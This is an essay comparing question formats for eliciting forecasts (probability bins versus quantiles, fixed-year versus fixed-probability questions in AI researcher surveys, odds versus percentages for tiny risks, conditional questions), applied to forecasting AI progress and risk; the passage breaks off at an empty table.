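Tests in simulated worlds, such as *CivWorldBench* and *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid some of these difficulties, because no model can have memorised how a new simulation ends. An organiser could also keep the simulation running until the event happens, or rerun it thousands of times from the same starting point to find the true distribution of dates. But a model that predicts a strategy game well might still be bad at predicting when a company will release a product.

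## Experiments that ask for the same uncertainty in different formats

Unlike platform records, an experiment can keep the event the same and change only the question format. If organisers assign people to formats at random, a difference in answers between formats can't come from the subject, the time horizon or who chose to take part.

Most of these experiments compare two formats. In the fixed-value format, forecasters are given a value or range and estimate a probability, such as the chance that a benchmark score will be below 60, or between 60 and 70. Deadline questions use this format, with a date as the value. In the fixed-probability format, forecasters are given a probability and estimate the corresponding value, such as the score that the result has a 25% chance of staying below. People's answers in the two formats often don't fit the same cumulative distribution, although a coherent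 forecaster's answers would.

### Bins against quantiles

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people online and had them forecast quantities in five surveys. They wrote five forms with six questions each. For one question, participants forecast the value of the US dollar in Russian roubles on May 31, 2024. In the fixed-value version, they divided 100% among five bins: below 80 roubles, 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95, and 95 or more. In the fixed-probability version, they gave their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

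Each person answered the same two forms in the first and fifth surveys, but with the formats swapped. Someone who answered form A in bins and form B in quantiles in the first survey answered A in quantiles and B in bins in the fifth. The surveys in between used the other three forms.

The main question was how reliably each format separates good forecasters from bad ones. One measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 if people's accuracy on one question is unrelated to their accuracy on the others, and approaches 1 if people rank in the same order on every question.

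| Form | Bins, first survey | Bins, fifth survey | Quantiles, first survey | Quantiles, fifth survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| E | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Scores from quantiles were more consistent than scores from bins on every form in both surveys. Consistency averaged 0.67 for quantiles and 0.36 for bins, and on form A the scores from bins were almost entirely noise. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, an organiser would need about 22 bin questions to match the consistency of six quantile questions.

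People's accuracy in the first survey also predicted their accuracy in the fifth better when they gave quantiles (a correlation of 0.58) than when they used bins (0.26). Because the formats were swapped, each correlation compares one set of six questions with a different set. Scores from the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and fifth surveys for quantiles, and 17% for bins.

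Most of the gap between the two correlations comes from noise in the six-question scores. With very long tests, the correlations would be roughly 0.87 for quantiles and 0.72 for bins, estimated by dividing each correlation by the average alpha. Skill at filling in bins therefore seems fairly stable too, but six questions are too few to measure it.

Participants also made more errors and showed more signs of confusion with quantiles than with bins, according to the preprint of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, which counts 36 questions. Some participants gave five numbers that didn't rise from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. A few lists ran backwards, and others rose and then fell, as if the participant were drawing the height of a bell curve.

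### Reliable rankings and accurate forecasts

These figures show that quantile scores rank people more consistently, but not that quantiles produce more accurate forecasts. A format could make everyone's forecasts less accurate and still rank people consistently.

Zhu and colleagues also scored bins with the ordered Brier score and quantiles with the S-score, so a difference in results could come from either the format or the scoring rule. A fairer test of accuracy would convert each person's quantiles into probabilities for the same five bins and score both sets of answers with the ordered Brier score.

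The scoring rule may explain much of the difference in reliability. Suppose one person is sure that the dollar will be worth about 100 roubles, another is sure it will be worth about 150, and the true figure is 92. If they answer in bins, both put 100% on "95 or more" and get the same score. If they answer in quantiles, the first misses by 8 roubles and the second by 58, so a score that depends on distance will rate the first forecast higher.

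Bins also reveal part of the answer. A participant who doesn't know what a rouble is worth can tell from the bins that the question writer expects a figure of around 80 to 95. Participants who have to supply quantiles get no such hint, so their scores depend more on what they already know.

Zhu and colleagues used a simulation to look for other sources of noise in scores from bins. When the outcome was close to what forecasters should have expected, the scores were bunched together, which made it hard to tell good forecasters from bad. When the outcome was surprising, only bad forecasters who had put extreme probabilities in the wrong place and been lucky could get a perfect score, so a single question of that kind can put some of the worst forecasters at the top of the ranking.

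Confusion about the format could also make quantile scores look reliable. Suppose everyone is equally skilled and scores differ only by chance, except that one person in ten misunderstands quantiles and scores two standard deviations worse on every question. Alpha for six questions would then be 0.68, about the same as in the experiment, even though the only consistent difference between people would be whether they understood the instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because quantiles also did better in the simulation. But an organiser who uses quantiles to find talented forecasters, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, should first check that the low scorers understood the task.

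### Producing a range and judging one

Older experiments concentrated on calibration, and their results mostly favour asking for probabilities. In 1999, Peter Juslin, Pia Wennerholm and Henrik Olsson found that people looked far more overconfident when they produced ranges than when they gave probabilities for statements about the same kind of quantity, an effect psychologists call format dependence. Summarising earlier results in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) report that people gave fairly realistic probabilities for statements such as "Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants", but that often only about 40% of the ranges they were 100% sure of contained the true value.

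That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the statement about Burma concerns one side of the distribution and a range has two ends. Hansson and colleagues therefore had people judge ranges that others had produced. Twenty students gave ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 ranges at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Another 20 students saw those ranges without the confidence levels and gave the probability that each one contained the true population.

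The students who judged the ranges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points on average. The published test statistics imply that the students who produced the ranges were overconfident by roughly 16 points more. When the judges later produced their own ranges for the same countries, they did about as badly as the original producers.

In *Subjective probability intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) report two further experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged ranges instead of producing them. They used this finding to develop a method for obtaining better ranges. A computer shows someone a range and asks how likely it is to contain the answer. If the organiser wants a 90% range and the person says 70%, the computer shows wider ranges until the person says 90%. The final range is less overprecise than one the person would have produced directly.

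Not every experiment has found that calibration depends on the format. David Budescu and Ning Du (2007) had accounting students forecast the prices of 40 shares, both as ranges and as the probability of a price above $20, and found similar calibration in the two formats. The students' 50% ranges were too wide, their 70% ranges were about right and their 90% ranges were too narrow. Each student answered in every format and at every confidence level, which may have made them adjust their ranges more carefully.

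### Why a handful of memories gives a narrow range

Hansson and colleagues explain format dependence with what they call naïve sampling. They assume that people remember a few similar cases, report them without bias, and treat them as representative of all such cases.

Suppose someone doesn't know Burma's population but remembers the populations of three other Asian countries as 20, 50 and 70 million (invented figures). Asked for a range that is certain to contain Burma's population, this person answers 20 to 70 million. But if the four countries' populations are like four random draws, Burma has a one-in-four chance of being the smallest and a one-in-four chance of being the largest, so the range will miss half the time.

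If someone remembers n cases, the range from the smallest to the largest has a probability of (n − 1)/(n + 1) of containing a new case. That is 50% for three cases, 75% for seven and 90% for 19. Hansson and colleagues ran two million rounds of a simulation with real population figures. With three remembered countries, the "100%" ranges again contained about half of the true values.

The same problem affects narrower ranges, for two reasons. A small sample tends to be less spread out than the whole population. If someone remembers four values from a bell curve and gives the middle half of them as a 50% range, it will contain only 39% of the population, even if it's centred in the right place. The centre is usually off as well, which reduces the figure to 34%.

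Judging a range avoids both errors. Someone who is shown "20 to 70 million" can recall a few Asian countries and count how many fall inside the range. If the range contains half of all Asian countries, on average half of the recalled ones will fall inside it. Someone who recalls only three countries can answer only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so single answers are crude but right on average.

This works only if the judge remembers different cases. If the person who produced the range also judged it using the same three countries, all three would fall inside it and that person would answer 100%. Hansson and colleagues suggest that shared memories may explain why their judges were still overconfident by 10 points. Forecasters who follow the same news and trend lines have much more in common than students guessing populations, so a second opinion on a colleague's range may help them less.

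Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) developed this idea into a full model in *The naïve intuitive statistician*, and *The samplr package*, software for simulating human judgment, uses the same approach to confidence ranges. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, people may not learn to widen their ranges because the right correction depends on the shape of the distribution, which they usually don't know.

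The model predicts that experts should do better because they can remember more cases, and Hansson and colleagues say that experts often are better calibrated. But *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) cites several studies that found overprecision in experts as well as novices. Remembering more cases also doesn't help much if the cases tend to move together, as AI benchmarks do.

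### Asking about every bin

Haran and colleagues' remedy is to show people the whole range of possible values, divided into bins, and have them give each bin a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. To get a 90% range from the answers, a computer starts with the most likely bin and adds neighbouring bins until their total probability reaches 90%, taking only part of the last bin if necessary.

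They compared this with asking for a 90% range directly in three experiments:

| What people estimated | People | Hit rate of 90% ranges | Hit rate of ranges from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

Bins raised the hit rate every time, but brought it close to 90% only in the first experiment. In that experiment, participants also gave 5% and 95% quantiles as two separate answers. The ranges between these quantiles contained the temperature 74% of the time, the same share as ranges requested as a single answer, although they were about as wide as the ranges from bins (33°F compared with 32°F).

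The two weather experiments exaggerate the benefit of bins, because the true temperatures were near the middle of the scale. In the Washington experiment, one group saw bins covering −15°F to 84°F and another saw −65°F to 134°F. Both scales were centred on 34.5°F, and the true temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. Someone who knew nothing about Washington's weather could have done well by putting most of the probability in the middle bins.

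The experiment on presidents was designed to control for hints from the scale. Everyone knew that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999, whichever format they used, and the right answers were spread over the century. Bins still raised the hit rate by 23 points, so such hints can't be the only reason they help.

The improvement with bins came from wider ranges, which averaged 36 years instead of 18 for the questions about presidents. People's best guesses didn't improve, since the centres of the ranges were about as far from the truth in both formats in all three experiments.

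Anyone can get a 100% hit rate by answering "1900 to 1999" every time, so a higher hit rate doesn't by itself show that the forecasts improved. The interval score for a 90% range adds one point for each year of width and 20 points for each year between the range and the truth. Lower scores are better, so 18 extra years of width improve the score if they reduce the average distance by more than 0.9 years. About 23% of the correct answers were outside even the wider ranges. If the extra width was split evenly between the two ends, the wider ranges were nine years closer to each of those answers, which alone reduces the average distance by about two years. The wider ranges were therefore probably better forecasts.

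The number of bins also affects the answer. In the Washington experiment, people who saw 10 main bins gave some probability to 4.2 bins on average, and people who saw 20 gave some to 6.4. Forecasts of the same width would have covered roughly twice as many bins, so the finer bins led to narrower forecasts. The effect on hit rates wasn't statistically significant.

Haran and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of using bins carries over to later ranges. People who had already used bins for eight presidents gave 90% ranges averaging 20.8 years for the next eight, compared with 15.6 years for people who started with ranges. The effect was modest, since the same people's ranges from bins were much wider still. In Hansson and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, judging ranges first made no difference to the ranges people produced afterwards.

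Bins don't guarantee good calibration outside the laboratory either. The economists in the Philadelphia Fed's survey have used them for decades, but their forecasts for one to two years ahead still seem too narrow.

The hint that bins give helps people avoid ranges that are too narrow, but it's a drawback when the aim is to rank forecasters. Haran and colleagues' preference for bins is therefore compatible with Zhu and colleagues' preference for quantiles.

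### Fixed years and fixed probabilities in surveys of AI researchers

The largest experiments on date questions are surveys of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts has run several since 2016, asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, the fixed-probability version asks how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such machines exist. The fixed-value version, which the surveys call "fixed years", asks how likely it is that they will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, point out that the two versions are logically equivalent, except that they sample different points on the same curve. Yet the surveyed researchers' answers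 differed between the two versions on every prediction question.

The 2023 survey is the clearest case. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received answers from 2,778 researchers and randomly assigned half of them to each version of the question. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves for each version. The average curve reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence after 17 years when researchers gave years for fixed probabilities, and after 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

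The two groups would therefore give opposite answers to a simple deadline question. The fixed-probability group thinks such machines will probably exist within 20 years, and the fixed-years group thinks they probably won't.

| Survey | Time to machine intelligence with fixed probabilities, compared with fixed years |
|---|---|
| 2016 | About 29% shorter |
| 2019 | 57% shorter |
| 2023 | 50% shorter |

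The 2019 figure comes from a separate survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*. The 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. The figures in the table can't be read as a trend, because the first two come from regressions on individual answers and the last compares group averages. The 2016 effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

The 17-year gap between the two versions is larger than most of the changes in forecasts that get attention. Between 2022 and 2023, for example, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. That shift was real, since both surveys combined the two versions. Even the 2023 fixed-years group's forecast of 34 years was shorter than the 37 years from the whole 2022 survey. But if AI Impacts had switched from one version to the other between surveys, that change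 alone could have produced a bigger shift. Anyone comparing forecasts from different surveys therefore needs to check which version each one used.

Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues average the two. Their surveys also covered narrower tasks (39 in 2023), such as building a payment website or fine-tuning a language model. Comparing how well each version predicted which of these tasks would be feasible by now could help to show which is more accurate. The comparison would have to include the tasks that AI still can't do, or it would favour the fixed-probability version just because its dates are earlier.

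Both versions also produced incoherent answers. In 2023, 196 people gave lower probabilities for later deadlines, even though an event can't be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one. Seven of them gave probabilities that added up to 100% on at least one question, so they may have read the three deadlines as separate time periods. In the fixed-probability version, some people wrote "never" or "infinity", because someone who thinks an event has only a 70% chance of ever happening can't name a date by which it is 90% likely. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years. The fixed-years version avoids this problem because people who think the event may never happen can simply give lower probabilities.

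The description of the event can matter more than the format. Some researchers were asked when machines would be able to do every task. Others first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and were then asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. In 2023, the 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. In 2016, among people asked about fixed years, the probability given for 20 years ahead was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations, according to AI Impacts' *some survey results*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The difference may come from thinking about particular jobs first or from interpreting the question differently.

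### When forecasters ignore the deadline

A yes-or-no question with a deadline is equivalent to a date question only if the forecaster's probability rises by the right amount as the deadline gets later. In a test described in Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers asked forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within three months or within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

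If the regime has the same chance of falling every month, a 40% chance of falling within three months means a 60% chance of surviving them. The chance of surviving six months is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the chance of falling within six months is 64%, far more than the 41% forecast. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives 28%, close to their forecast of 24%.

The table shows the median date that each answer implies, again assuming a constant monthly chance.

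| | Median implied by three-month answer | Median implied by six-month answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 4.1 months | 7.9 months |
| Superforecasters | 12.8 months | 15.2 months |

Doubling the time to the deadline nearly doubles the time to the ordinary forecasters' implied date. If someone answers 41% whatever the deadline, their implied median date is always about 1.3 times as far away as the deadline, so it depends on the deadline the question writer chose and hardly at all on the forecaster's beliefs about Syria.

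Asking about several deadlines doesn't solve this. The ordinary forecasters gave the regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six, which leaves only 1% for the second three months and 59% for later or never. These answers pass the monotonicity check, but they would make sense only if the forecasters expected the danger to be almost over after three months.

Too little adjustment might also explain the gap in the AI surveys. Suppose a researcher believes that high-level machine intelligence has the same chance of arriving each year, with a median of 24 years. The researcher answers the first question correctly, but then adjusts that answer only 70% as far as necessary for the other two.

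| Question | Correct answers | Answers with too little adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | 25%, 44%, 69% | 25%, 38%, 55% |
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 4, 24, 80 | 4, 18, 57 |

With fixed probabilities, the median is now 18 years. With fixed years, the probability reaches 50% after about 34 years, if it rises in a straight line between the 20-year and 40-year answers. A single belief, combined with a habit of adjusting too little, therefore produces nearly the same gap as the 2023 survey, where the figures were 17 and 34 years. Adjusting too little makes the fixed-years median later, because the probabilities at distant deadlines are too low, and the fixed-probabilities median earlier, because the distant quantiles are too early.

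Insufficient adjustment is only one possible explanation. The fixed years might also work like bins, by suggesting to researchers that the event is decades away. Reversing the order of the questions would help test the first explanation. If the same researcher started with the 40-year deadline or the 90% date and still adjusted only 70% as far as necessary, the gap would reverse, with medians of about 19 years for fixed years and 41 years for fixed probabilities.

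## Which formats to use when eliciting forecasts of AI risk

Quantity questions suit AI capabilities that someone measures regularly, especially if the same forecasters also answer a few deadline questions as a check. For catastrophes, which have very small probabilities, yes-or-no questions are almost the only option, and nobody can score the answers in time to use the result. Current surveys use a mix of formats but rarely use two for the same event.

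### What current surveys ask

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the main source of forecasts about catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on the relevant risks from June to October. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting stopped on October 31, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

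The institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month, asking five or six questions each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, quantiles with the pinball loss and single best guesses with squared error.

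The table compares these two with the survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed.

| Survey | Probability by a fixed year | Quantity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Human extinction by 2100 | Benchmark scores, cost of green hydrogen | First "advanced AI" |
| LEAP | AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040 | FrontierMath score, AI's share of US electricity | AI completing eight-hour software tasks |
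| Survey for 2025 | Rises in OpenAI's official risk ratings | Five benchmarks, revenue, public concern | High-level machine intelligence |

Some LEAP questions don't fit any of these columns. In one, forecasters rate how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale from 5 (a leading brand of windscreen wiper) to 10 (the rise of humans). The Forecasting Research Institute reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The answer is a matter of opinion, so LEAP will never resolve the question, and we can't learn from repeated surveys whether people were right to change their minds.

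Other questions resolve by a vote of the panel, which makes the answers hard to interpret. Panellists forecast what share of the panel will describe AI progress up to the end of 2030 as "rapid". The experts' average was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues present as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist might give rapid progress a 30% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. With squared-error scoring, their best answer is the expected vote share, 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%. They would answer 30% if they read the question as asking for a probability, and 10% if they gave the most likely vote share. Asking directly for the probability of rapid progress would avoid this ambiguity.

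### What the resolved questions show

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat a simple extrapolation of the trend.

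Those averages pool all the formats, but the survey for 2025 allows a rough look at binary questions alone. The median forecasts that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for biological and chemical weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

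Three questions about one company's ratings are weak evidence about binary questions in general. The survey's quantity forecasts were also mixed, good for some benchmarks but poor for revenue. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and Epoch AI puts the result at about 0.6%.

Most of LEAP's deadlines are still ahead, but some forecasts have already turned out too low. The median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and it reached 94% in 2026. Anyone who judges LEAP now will see mainly underestimates, because a record score can pass a forecast at any time, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until its deadline.

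Date forecasts also lose a lot of information when they are summarized. In early 2026 LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected to describing the superforecasters' answers as "bullish", and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report differed greatly from the published summary. By July, AI had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Publishing the probability for each year would have left less room for argument than calling the answers "bullish".

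### A deadline question with a complicated answer

A yes-or-no question with a deadline can mix uncertainty about whether something will happen with uncertainty about when. In *Wave 2* (2025), LEAP asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one at the time. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

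The question resolves Yes only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably not possible without AI. Many forecasters who gave low forecasts pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. They thought this made the early deadlines almost impossible to meet, however good AI became at mathematics.

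If mathematicians published an AI-assisted proof at the end of 2026, a year before LEAP's first deadline, the Clay Institute's two-year wait would run until the end of 2028. The 2027 question could then depend on whether the institute made a suitable statement before it awarded the prize. A panellist who gave 3% because they expected the institute's process to be slow would get the same score as one who gave 3% because they doubted AI's ability, although only the second would have been wrong about AI. Asking separately about a checked proof and the institute's decision would have distinguished the two panellists.

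### Very small probabilities

Forecasts of extinction have no useful score for most of the time before they resolve. If the event happens, nobody will be left to score them, and if it doesn't, the result barely distinguishes one forecaster from another. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen, their log scores are about −0.01 and −0.0001. It would take about 300 such independent questions, all resolving No, to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

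Organisers could instead trust the people with the best records on short-term questions. In the tournament, however, people who were more accurate on those questions didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This test was fairly weak, because it had only 38 questions and many of them resolved the way simple trends suggested. The questions due in 2030 may help. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

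The choice of average also matters much more for tiny probabilities than for ordinary ones. If five forecasters give 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%, their median is 0.1%, but their mean is 4.2%, nearly all of it from the 20% forecast. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.11%.

Answers of exactly zero also cause problems. If the first forecaster says 0% instead of 0.001%, the geometric mean falls to zero. Leaving that answer out raises the geometric mean to 0.38% and the median to 0.55%, because it removes the most sceptical forecaster. On four extinction questions in the tournament, between 3% and 6% of the answers were zero, and superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros, according to figures in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. Some of them may have meant "too small to bother with". An organiser can avoid the ambiguity by asking anyone who enters zero whether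 they mean less than one in a million, less than one in a billion, or impossible.

### Percentages and odds

The response scale can change people's estimates of small probabilities by several orders of magnitude. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for percentages and others for odds in the form "1 in N", after showing the second group examples of unlikely events. The median estimate of extinction risk was a few percent among people who gave percentages and less than one in a million among those who gave odds.

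One likely reason is that most percentages in everyday life are between 1% and 99%, so someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2%. With odds, people are more likely to think of lotteries. The examples may also matter, because 1 in 20 looks enormous next to a 1-in-300,000 chance of a rare accident. But the survey changed both the scale and the examples, so separating their effects would take four groups, with percentages or odds, each with and without examples.

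Neither median should be described as what the public believes. A headline such as "the public sees a 3% chance of extinction" reports the answer to one version of a question, and another version would have produced a headline about a negligible risk. The effect is probably smaller for experts who had settled views before the survey and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, but a survey of the public can't show how much smaller. Even a tenfold effect would turn an expert median of 3% into 0.3%.

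Organisers who need a probability should randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, and publish the median for each format. Any examples should cover the whole scale, including fairly likely events, so that they don't all push answers in the same direction. The answer box also has to accept very small numbers. Metaculus's slider stops at 0.1%, so someone who thinks a risk is one in a million has to overstate it a thousandfold.

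### Arguments for each format

The main argument for binary questions is that everyone knows what the answer means and how to score it. The usual objection is that each one provides little information, though how much it provides depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a benchmark result follows a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 5. One forecaster reports this distribution, and a rival reports the same curve centred on 65. The table shows the accurate forecaster's average lead in score after one question.

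| Question | Average lead in log score |
|---|---|
| What will the score be? | 0.50 |
| Will it be above 60? | 0.31 |
| Will it be above 70? | 0.10 |
| Will it be above 80? | 0.001 |

A yes-or-no question with a well-placed threshold keeps more than half of a quantity question's power to tell two forecasts apart, while one with a badly placed threshold keeps almost none. Questions about dramatic AI breakthroughs within a year or two tend to have badly placed thresholds. Asking about a series of thresholds solves this but requires more questions. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* uses 18 thresholds for a single measurement. At one point its prices implied a median of a little over 20 hours, with a middle 50% range of about 15 to 31 hours.

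Quantity questions resolve on schedule, and they show how unsure each forecaster is. Murphy and colleagues estimate that forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in LEAP's quantile forecasts, and disagreement between forecasters accounts for the rest. A survey that collected only best guesses would miss that 49%. But LEAP collects only the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so the estimate relies on fitted curves for the rest of the distribution. This is a weakness for work on risk, because the most dangerous outcomes may lie in the fastest 5% of forecasts. Also collecting the 5% and 95% quantiles, as the 2022 tournament did, would help.

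The stronger objection to quantity questions is that they measure stand-ins for what people care about. RE-Bench, for example, tests AI on research tasks with quick, clear feedback. Epoch AI points out that real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't show that AI can automate AI research. Quantity questions also aren't always clearer than event questions. LEAP excluded a question about AI use in school lessons from its analysis because panellists had read it in opposite ways.

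Date questions are useful for planning because someone building a safety system wants to know how long they have. LEAP used one to ask when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians from 2031 to 2033, and all three groups of forecasters gave a 5% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. The 5% date may be more useful than the median to someone preparing for rapid change, but most published timelines leave it out.

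Date questions are a poor way to find out who forecasts well, because they resolve slowly and the early results are biased. A series of yes-or-no questions with different deadlines provides most of the same planning information, and each question resolves by its deadline.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely something is if something else happens first. It can connect a long-term risk to an indicator that will resolve soon. If I is the indicator and C the catastrophe, then

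P(C) = P(I) × P(C if I) + (1 − P(I)) × P(C if not I).

Suppose Dana gives an AI system a 30% chance of passing a dangerous-capability test by 2028, and puts the long-term risk at 4% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Dana's overall estimate is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%. Eli gives a pass a 10% chance and puts the risk at 10% if it happens and 1% otherwise, which also comes to 1.9%. Their answers would be identical in a survey of overall risk alone, but if a system passes the test, Dana's estimate should rise to 4% and Eli's to 10%.

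Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest that forecasting tournaments can track short-term events that might lead to a later catastrophe. But only the forecasts of the short-term events get scored. If a system passes the test in 2027, Dana's 30% will score better than Eli's 10%, but nobody will know whether 4% or 10% was the better estimate of the risk.

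Conditional questions can still show why forecasters disagree. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they had different expectations of what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. More research on timelines would therefore do little to settle that disagreement.

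Conditional questions are also useful when the condition is met earlier than expected. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of AI and biological risk with 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. They thought the risk would be two to five times as high if AI reached a certain level of ability. They expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025, so their conditional estimates became estimates of the present risk. Asking the same people again without the condition would show whether they raised their estimates or decided that reaching the threshold meant less than they had thought.

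A conditional probability doesn't show what would happen if someone brought the condition about. Forecasters might assign a higher risk to futures in which governments halt AI development, because governments would be most likely to do so after a frightening incident. That answer would be sensible, but it wouldn't mean that a halt increases the risk.

### One capability in two formats

LEAP's spring 2026 survey came close to asking about one capability in two formats. The capability was how long a task AI can complete, as measured by METR's time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR records how long human experts take on a set of tasks, then fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

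The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance of it reaching 8 hours by 2030. These forecasts imply a 2.3-fold rise in about eight months, then a 2.4-fold rise over up to four years. Superforecasters expected a similar second rise to take about two years, from 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2028.

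The experts may have expected progress to slow down sharply, or expected METR to have trouble measuring longer tasks. The two medians may also have come from different people. But the gap could be an effect of the format, and LEAP's questions can't rule that out because the quantity and date questions never covered the same threshold on the same day. (On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.)

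A better design would start with one definition shared by all the questions, such as "the longest 80% time horizon that METR has published for any AI system by this date, using the current version of its test". The word "published" matters because METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure models some time after their release and may skip some models. The organiser should also ask for the probability that METR will stop publishing usable estimates, since longer horizons require tests with longer tasks.

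Next, the forecaster gives quantiles for two dates. These numbers are invented:

| Quantile | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 25% | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 100 hours |
| 75% | 32 hours | 300 hours |
| 95% | 90 hours | 1,500 hours |

On a separate page, the forecaster gives probabilities of 35%, 40% and 45% that the record will have reached 40 hours, a normal working week, by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. Half of the forecasters should see the deadline questions first and half the quantile questions first, in case the order affects their answers.

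The quantiles already limit those probabilities. For the end of 2027, 40 hours is between the 75% and 95% quantiles, so the chance of reaching it must be between 5% and 25%. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the two quantiles, the chance is 21%. The same method gives 69% for the end of 2029. A record can't fall, so the probability for 2028 must be between those for 2027 and 2029.

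| 40 hours reached by | Range the quantiles allow | Estimate from the quantiles | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
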